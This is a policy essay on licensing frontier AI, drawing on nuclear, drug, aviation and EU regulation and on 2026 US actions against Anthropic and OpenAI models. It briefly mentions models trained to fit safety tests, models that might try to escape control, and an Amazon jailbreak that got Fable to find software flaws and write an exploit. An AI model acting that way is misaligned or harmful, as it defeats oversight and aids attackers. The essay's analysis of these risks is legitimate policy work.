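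Nuclear engineers also began with very uncertain numbers. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the first full estimate of the risk from American reactors, using fault trees and related methods. The team put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island led to the sort of small leak that the study had identified as a major danger. The study's list of likely accidents had proved more useful than its overall figure, and regulators then used its methods much more.

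AI researchers could attempt such a study now, and it might show which safeguards matter most. But it would rest on weaker evidence than Rasmussen's, because his team had failure records for pumps, valves and pipes from other industries, and few parts of a new AI model have a comparable history.

### Whether weak tests count against a licence

Opponents of licensing can use this to argue that an official shouldn't have a veto without a test good enough to justify it. Suppose developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A poor test that caught 30% of the dangerous models and wrongly failed 20% of the safe ones would stop three dangerous models and 38 safe ones. The other seven dangerous models would go on sale with official approval, which might make customers less careful. A test that caught 90% and wrongly failed 10% would stop nine dangerous models and 19 safe ones. A better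 test strengthens the case for a veto, but whether even the second test would be worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model does.

Supporters answer that people seldom develop good tests until somebody has to pass them. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that their products worked, but the FDA didn't set out in detail what that meant until 1970. By then companies had a strong reason to learn how to run proper trials. An AI developer that had to prove its safeguards worked would likewise have a reason to pay for research on how to measure them.

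But controlled trials already worked when Congress required drug companies to use them in 1962. Britain's Medical Research Council had published a famous one in 1948, in which doctors randomly assigned 107 tuberculosis patients to bed rest alone or bed rest with the antibiotic streptomycin. After six months, 14 of the 52 patients on bed rest alone had died, compared with four of the 55 who also got the drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards developed alongside those of researchers, and that cancer specialists, especially at the National Cancer Institute, did much to shape its system of phased trials. Nobody has yet published an equally convincing way to measure whether an AI model would try to escape control.

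Licensing could also give companies a reason to choose tests their models will pass, and training can then fit the models to those tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can, including how they reached their conclusions. Competitors could then try each other's methods, and independent scientists could tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one. A government could require this before it had any power to refuse a release. Companies would still resist publishing some of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions in November show, so somebody would need the authority to decide which secrets to protect.

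Tests of ability can already give an official fair grounds to demand safeguards, for example when a model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a known virus, but tests can't yet justify certifying that a very capable model is free of harmful aims. For misalignment, METR (2026) concluded in a June progress report that periodically assessing a whole company was more promising than assessing each model at its public release. Assessors could then examine the models that a company's own staff were using, and compare earlier test results with how those models had behaved in real work.

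## Whether regulators can be competent, independent and bound by rules

METR could judge Anthropic's evidence because it had skilled staff, access to confidential data and some freedom to disagree in public. A government regulator needs all three, and it also needs legal limits because, unlike METR, it can force a company to withdraw a product.

### Staff, pay and access

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff in 2025 and a budget of a little under $1 billion. That is roughly $10 million for each operating reactor, though the Commission also regulates fuel plants and radioactive materials in hospitals. It keeps inspectors permanently at every nuclear power station, and they can go anywhere on the site. The FAA has more than 7,000 people working on aviation safety. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, had about 3,500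 staff in 2024. It bases teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal documents that investors don't see.

Compulsory fees from nuclear operators cover most of the cost of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and compulsory fees from banks cover most of the cost of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In 1989, when many savings banks were failing, Congress exempted the main bank supervisors from ordinary federal pay scales so that they could compete with banks for staff.

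The American government's main body for testing AI has about $15 million a year. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, and $26 million to do the bare minimum. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, before Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

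More money would help only if the centre could use it to hire the right people. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers. Congress could give the centre the same freedom over pay that it gave bank supervisors, though even they can't match the salaries at a leading AI developer.

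Neither AI body has a bank examiner's right of entry. The American centre tests models under voluntary agreements, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains, and the British institute has no direct regulatory powers. Yet the companies' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, according to Transformer. The American centre may have reported some findings privately, but the comparison suggests that a well-funded team can learn a lot without legal powers, as long as the companies want its help.

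A regulator can have access and staff and still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own conduct and concluded that its supervisors had noticed many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

The American AI centre also has very little protection from politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By then the administration had arranged for three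 of the centre's senior officials to report to two White House advisers, under a plan that Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described in October.

In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The ban can't have been complete, because NIST has since posted draft guidelines and assessments of Chinese models. But Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that the centre had stopped reporting how far Chinese models repeat official propaganda, although the president's own AI plan asked for such research. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have more protection, because they serve fixed five-year terms and no more than three can belong to the same party. That protection weakened in June 2025, when President Trump dismissed one of them without giving a reason.

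### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

A large regulator still depends on what companies tell it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. By 2019, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators.

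In 2011 Boeing decided to fit the 737, a design from the 1960s, with larger engines instead of developing a new aircraft. The engines sat further forward, and in certain manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. The original version was meant for rare high-speed manoeuvres, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees.

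In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version could repeatedly move the tail by 2.5 degrees, and a false reading from a single sensor could set it off. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents detailing the change. FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

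Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the differences from older 737s small. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, but one of its test pilots took more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency.

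The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta led the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down more than 20 times, until the aircraft hit the sea and all 189 people aboard died. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

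Boeing's silence explains much of this, but not all. The House committee also found signs of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees rather than the public. On the 737 MAX, for instance, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but their managers sided with Boeing. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

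Congress changed the delegation system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, the FAA has to approve each delegate, and a manager who interferes with a delegate's work can face a fine. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. A month later, an expert group set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing's delegates could still face retaliation.

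There is still a reasonable case for delegation. The FAA used it heavily from February 2009 to January 2025, when no American airline had a major fatal crash. Delegation worked well for familiar equipment, which both sides understood, but failed on new software that changed late in development while the people judging its safety were still relying on an old description. An AI model changes far more often than an airliner, so its assessors would need to hear about every significant change and be able to take their concerns directly to the government.

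### Private assessors and who should choose them

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments hand much of the work of regulating AI to private firms. The government would set the required results, such as a limit on a particular kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these firms and obey its rules. The firms could pay competitive salaries and would compete to find cheaper and better ways of making AI safe. A firm that produced poor results would lose its licence. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have a similar but narrower role.

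This could make regulators much more competent. But the developer would choose and pay its own regulator, just as Enron chose and paid its auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they were selling, and could switch agencies if they disliked the grade. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

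Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to check private regulators' results and punish the lenient ones. That should work for frequent harms such as fraud, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a lenient regulator lets its clients run a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, while a strict one keeps the chance to 0.1%. The lenient regulator has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the strict one about 99%. After ten years without a catastrophe under either regulator, officials could hardly tell from the results which was lenient.

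Assigning assessors at random and paying them from a common fund would remove their incentive to please the client, as the Gujarat pollution experiment suggests. But if every assessor gets the same share of the work regardless of quality, they no longer gain business by developing better methods. Anthropic's idea of assigning developers at random among the best-rated evaluators would keep some of that incentive, provided officials could recognise good work. That requires experts inside the government, so private assessors can replace only some of its officials.

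### The order of 2 June and the withdrawal of Fable 5

The American government's handling of AI releases in the summer of 2026 shows what can happen when officials have strong powers and few rules for using them. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out in full. The order required national security agencies to design a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose whether to submit covered models for up to 30 days of review.

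The order expressly stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers would keep control over when they released a model. Levi, Ridgway and fellow lawyers warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that did not take part might find it harder to win government contracts.

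A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received an export-control directive requiring it to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

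Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that somebody had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The finding came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive had taken the matter to the White House, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

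Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find them and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit. If so, removing Fable took away only what attackers could get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the directive prevented any harm.

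On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

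*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition was so broad that Anthropic could lose access again even if it kept every commitment.

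### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The government's intervention was milder for OpenAI because it came before GPT-5.6 was released. Two White House offices asked the company to offer the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving customers one at a time, according to Quartz (2026).

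OpenAI complied, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. CAISI did further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The government gave inconsistent accounts of what it had done. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been cleared to release the model, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records that Lutnick had written a week earlier that his department had worked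 with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The White House was right that no law required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, which helps explain the soft compliance Jessica Ji described.

### Whether informal control is worse than a licence

People with very different views criticized the directive. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found it baffling that the government would cut close allies off from Anthropic's models while loosening controls on chip sales to China. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Anthropic's chief executive for frightening officials. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Just Security, which collected these reactions, argued for a more stable regulatory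 system.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, argues that the government had created a licensing system in disguise, with the usual faults of licensing and fewer of its protections. Nobody had suggested beforehand that officials might use export controls this way, so Anthropic could not have planned for it. The company got its models back through private talks that left no public record. Officials could use the same methods against any company they disliked.

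Londoño also infers that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The Fable case doesn't support that, because Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks to test the model's safeguards before release. The case instead suggests that cooperating gave the company no protection, which is a more awkward problem for the voluntary system.

His main comparison, with aviation, holds up well. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it published an order that named the aircraft and explained which new evidence from the Ethiopian crash had led it to reverse its earlier position. Boeing or an airline could have challenged the order in a federal appeals court. Export-control law gives companies much less protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from most of the ordinary rules on how agencies must act and how courts review them, though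 a company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution. Congress wrote the exemption for decisions about foreign threats, where speed and secrecy often matter, and it is poorly suited to a product that already has hundreds of millions of users.

Whether a licensing law would be fairer depends on its terms. If it let officials refuse any model they considered unsafe, they could act just as arbitrarily, and before the public had seen the model. The terms that protect against this include a published test for when the government may act, written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal. Anthropic's statement of 12 June asked for a transparent process of this kind, set by statute.

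The administration has made only a little progress towards that. It finished its unpublished testing framework by the 1 August deadline but would not say who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

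### European product law and its late standards

The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to a system of published rules. Its section on high-risk uses copies the method Europe has used since the 1980s for toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. Legislators set only general requirements, for example that a toy must not choke a child. The European Commission then asks the European standards organisations to set the details, such as how small a part can be and how hard a tester should pull on it. Committees made up largely of industry engineers write the standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a product meeting it also meets the legal requirements it covers.

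The maker must then carry out a conformity assessment. For many products, it does the checks itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. A toy maker can do this if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant risks. Otherwise, it must send the toy to a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has judged competent. National authorities check products on the market and can have dangerous ones withdrawn.

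The AI Act applies this method to AI that helps to make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. Its requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Most makers can assess their own systems' compliance, but some makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body to do so unless they follow harmonised standards. AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing assessment procedure.

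Notified bodies have the same weakness as other private assessors, because the maker chooses and pays them. The German firm TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The auditors announced their visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. The EU responded in 2017 with a stricter law that requires unannounced visits and closer supervision of notified bodies. Fewer organisations then qualified as notified bodies, and makers had to queue for certificates. In 2023 the EU gave makers until 2027 or 2028 to move existing devices to the new rules.

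With AI, the delay came from the standards. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, but the committees missed the April 2025 deadline. Engineers can test whether a toy's eye comes off when pulled, but agreeing on a test for adequate human oversight or data quality is much harder. In October 2025 the standards organisations adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

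That would have been too late for companies that had to comply in August 2026. They could have shown compliance another way, but each would have had to guess what the authorities would accept. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules. Those for uses such as hiring and lending will now apply from December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028, a year late.

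The EU's rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models, started on time and involve no CE mark or notified body. Independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary code of practice, which took less than a year and appeared in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began. Developers can follow the code or show the Commission that they comply by other means. The code was much quicker to produce than harmonised standards partly because it leaves more to developers, who still define many of their own risk levels. The Commission's staff therefore have to judge whether those levels are strict enough, which takes the kind of expertise that the American centre has struggled to keep.

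## What approval rules have saved and cost in medicine and nuclear power

An official can err by approving a harmful or useless product, which statisticians call a Type I error, or by refusing or delaying a good one, a Type II error. Both can lead to deaths, but the public seldom hears about the good products it didn't get. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could find no case of Congress investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised its approvals were too frequent to count. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes him to explain why regulators are too cautious.

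People on both sides of the AI debate cite the record of medicine and nuclear power. This record is easy to misuse, because a study of whether reviews are too slow is little help in deciding whether approval should be required at all or how much evidence the regulator should demand.

### Whether to require approval at all

The best-known argument for requiring approval is the case of thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. West Germany had no law then requiring proof that a drug was safe, and thalidomide eventually went on sale in more than 40 countries. An American company applied to the FDA in 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and she had still not approved it in 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. Thalidomide injured about 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA found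 17 cases in the United States, where the American company had given samples to doctors as an experiment. Some of the mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that the delay saved 10,000 to 19,000 American babies from injury. The lower figure assumes the worldwide rate of injury and the higher one West Germany's. But Gieringer, who thought the FDA did more harm than good, doubted that further tests would have revealed the danger. When scientists later gave thalidomide to animals, 13 of 22 experiments failed to show its effect. Kelsey's caution saved American children because Europeans were already taking the drug. If every country had been equally cautious, the disaster might have happened in the first one to approve it.

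Some dangers appear only when people use a product in ways that no trial would include. In the 1960s about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere died after overusing a concentrated asthma inhaler. Nobody had seen such reactions in a clinic, and Gieringer thinks testing before sale would probably have missed them.

The best evidence on removing an approval requirement comes from much simpler products. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied medical devices such as ventilator tubing, which the FDA stopped reviewing before sale, mostly in the 1990s. Reported hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% relative to similar devices whose rules stayed the same. Deaths also seemed to fall, but each type of device had averaged only about one every five years. The price of medical procedures using the devices fell by 32% when an AI model matched devices to procedures, and by about 13% when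 human experts did the matching.

Rogers attributes the safety improvement mainly to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given makers some legal protection, and those that lost this protection faced a greater legal risk if a patient was injured. Large companies, which could pay damages, improved more than small ones. When the FDA freed another group of devices from review in 2015, their makers had already lost the legal protection, and safety did not change.

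The main weakness is that the FDA chose to deregulate devices with few reported injuries. The results support dropping the requirement for familiar, low-risk products, but they can't show what would have happened if the FDA had stopped reviewing pacemakers.

### How much evidence to demand

The classic example of a stricter standard is the 1962 American drug law, which required proof that a drug works in addition to the existing safety review. The number of new drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the change. He used the growth of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and used sales to estimate what patients would have gained from the missing ones. According to Gieringer, Peltzman put the cost to consumers at $350 million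 to $450 million a year and the benefits at only about $100 million.

Critics objected that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline, which had begun some months before the law took effect and also happened in other countries. Drug companies may have become more careful after thalidomide without being told to. Gieringer points out that sales are also a poor measure of a medicine's value, because worthless patent medicines once sold very well. Even so, later research using data from the 1970s also found that regulation had substantially reduced the number of new drugs. The direction of his result is therefore more believable than its size.

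A comparison of medical devices in Europe and the United States supports the stricter American standard. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that the EU had approved between 2005 and 2010. At the time, Europe generally required evidence that a device was safe and performed as its maker intended, while the United States also required evidence that the riskiest devices helped patients. Of the devices approved first in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for differences such as device type and company size, the researchers estimated that the risk was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU. The margin of error was wide, from 1.4 to 6.2 times, partly because only 11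 of the devices approved first in the United States had an alert or recall.

Companies could choose where to apply first, and those with weaker products had a reason to choose Europe, so some of the difference may come from the devices themselves. An alert also doesn't always mean a patient was injured, and the study didn't count patients who benefited from getting a device early. That benefit may have been smaller than it looks. In TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, one of the researchers said that European doctors seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending a device. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 study of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. They estimated that American testing requirements were close to the best level and that Europe would have gained from more testing.

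Rogers also studied 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, for which the FDA relaxed its standard but still required clearance. Makers could use a review that cost an average of $24 million instead of the most demanding one, which cost $75 million, according to a survey of 204 companies. Patents and new devices more than doubled, and small companies with little experience of the FDA gained most. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries, though his preferred comparison suggested that more patients might have gone to hospital. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, had called the injury results in an earlier version of the study "mixed" and "somewhat noisy".

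### Balancing the two errors in a drug trial

The FDA usually wants a drug trial strict enough that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) argue that this limit should depend on the disease, since a patient with a fatal illness loses more when an effective drug is rejected than when a useless one is approved.

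They measure harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). The side effects of a useless drug score 0.07 per patient. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer, which doctors can treat much better, 0.05. The harm from wrong decisions is then:

harm = useless drugs approved × 0.07 + good drugs refused × severity of the disease

Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which half work. Each trial gives the drug to 1,027 patients and a placebo to another 1,027, the size their model recommends for pancreatic cancer. Leaving out harm during the trials, the results would be:

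| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs refused | Harm if the disease is pancreatic cancer | Harm if the disease is prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.3 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| 27.9% | 13.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

For pancreatic cancer, the looser limit approves about 13 more useless drugs but also nine more good ones, and total harm falls by four-fifths. For prostate cancer, the usual limit does better. The final version of the research, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

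These figures depend on the 2015 model's generous assumption that refusing a good drug harms patients by the whole burden of their disease, although the drugs it considers have only a small effect. If a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the harm in the table would be 0.8 under the usual limit and 1.0 under the looser one, so the usual limit would be better. The method is still useful because it makes regulators state how bad they think each mistake is.

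The FDA has moved only a little in this direction. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses disappointment that the first approach to trial design in the draft starts from the conventional limit on false approvals.

### How quickly to decide

A regulator can demand a lot of evidence and still review it quickly. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, 107 days after the company applied. Starting in 1992, drug companies paid fees to fund more reviewers, and the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But faster reviews could let more mistakes through.

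In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove dangerous. The FDA and Carpenter then each found errors in the other's data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

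Those percentages represent only about 24 drugs with problems, so the four or five warnings that Carpenter admitted missing mattered a lot. Riskier drugs may also take longer to review, which would put their approvals near the deadline. Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis in 2012, but Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that it left out obvious differences between the drugs and still contained errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was neutral. The finding is a reasonable warning about rushed decisions, but not evidence that slower reviews are always safer.

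The most famous claim about slow approval concerns beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* attributes thousands of deaths a year to the FDA's delays. One source of such figures is William Wardell, a drug researcher who wrote in 1978 that a beta-blocker called practolol "could now be saving 10,000 lives each year in the US". A large trial had found that practolol reduced deaths after heart attacks, but almost entirely in patients whose attack had damaged the front of the heart.

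But practolol had also injured many people. It went on sale in Britain in 1970, and in 1974 the authorities received reports of damage to patients' eyes, skin, hearing and intestines. By April 1976 Britain allowed it only in hospitals (Hansard, 1976). By that July, 14 patients who had taken it were reported to have died, 12 of whom had damaged intestines (Hansard, 1976). By April 1977 the authorities had about 1,350 reports of suspected injuries, though they couldn't be sure that practolol had caused them all (Hansard, 1977). *Testing times* (Abraham and Davis, 2006) calls it Britain's first drug disaster since thalidomide. Wardell knew about the injuries and thought doctors could by then make them "trivial by comparison" with the lives saved. Even if he was right, the example supports quick approval much less than people who repeat the figure usually suggest.

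Other beta-blockers make a better case. In 1981 a trial showed that timolol prevented deaths after heart attacks, and the FDA estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Time's *Hope after heart attacks* reports that the government ended its own trial of propranolol early that autumn, because the drug was working so well, and that an official gave a similar estimate of at least 6,500 lives. Gieringer calculated that 4,000 to 5,800 people had died in the seven months between the publication of the timolol results and its approval. He then counted seven years of delay from 1974, when the first evidence appeared, and arrived at 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

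Researchers spent most of those seven years finding out whether the drugs worked. American doctors could also legally prescribe propranolol throughout, because the FDA had approved it for other heart conditions in 1968, but many were reluctant to use a drug for an unapproved purpose. Gieringer's calculation also assumes that every suitable patient would have received a beta-blocker at once. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues later found that only 21% of suitable older patients in New Jersey received one after a heart attack between 1987 and 1992. At that rate, Gieringer's total would fall to between about 9,500 and 14,700, still comparable to the number of babies thalidomide injured.

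Gieringer's broader estimate, that each year of delay for all new drugs causes 37,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade, is weaker. It relies largely on his guesses, informed by experts, about how much of the fall in deaths since 1950 came from new drugs. Most of that fall came from drugs approved before 1962, when the FDA's delays were short.

### What nuclear rules cost, and what happened without the reactors

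American nuclear regulators added many requirements in the 1970s, sometimes forcing builders to redo finished parts of a plant. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, reported in 1990 that the new rules had increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41% over the decade, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared construction costs in several countries. They found that American reactors unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident typically cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build, while costs fell in South Korea. Critics replied that the comparison left out interest payments, which grow with delays, and used Korean figures that nobody outside the industry had checked.

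Regulation explains only part of the increase. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers, though safety rules may have required some of that supervision. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licence in 2012, about four years after the company applied. Construction took until 2024, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. A quicker licence would have saved only a little of that time.

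None of these studies estimates how many accidents the stricter rules prevented, so they can't show whether the rules were worth the extra cost. Giving up nuclear power can also put lives at risk. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared price rises, temperatures and deaths in 21 Japanese cities. They estimated that people there used less heating because of the higher prices, and that at least 1,280 more of them died in cold weather by 2014 as a result. By comparison, the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, while local authorities have counted more than 2,300 from the disruption that followed the disaster.

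Germany also closed reactors after Fukushima and replaced much of their output with coal power. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to model how the country would have produced its electricity if the reactors had stayed open. In a 2019 draft, they estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. In the published version, they estimated a total social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths. Both results depend on the model. They also concern the closure of working plants, so they are better evidence against a hasty shutdown than against careful licensing of new plants.

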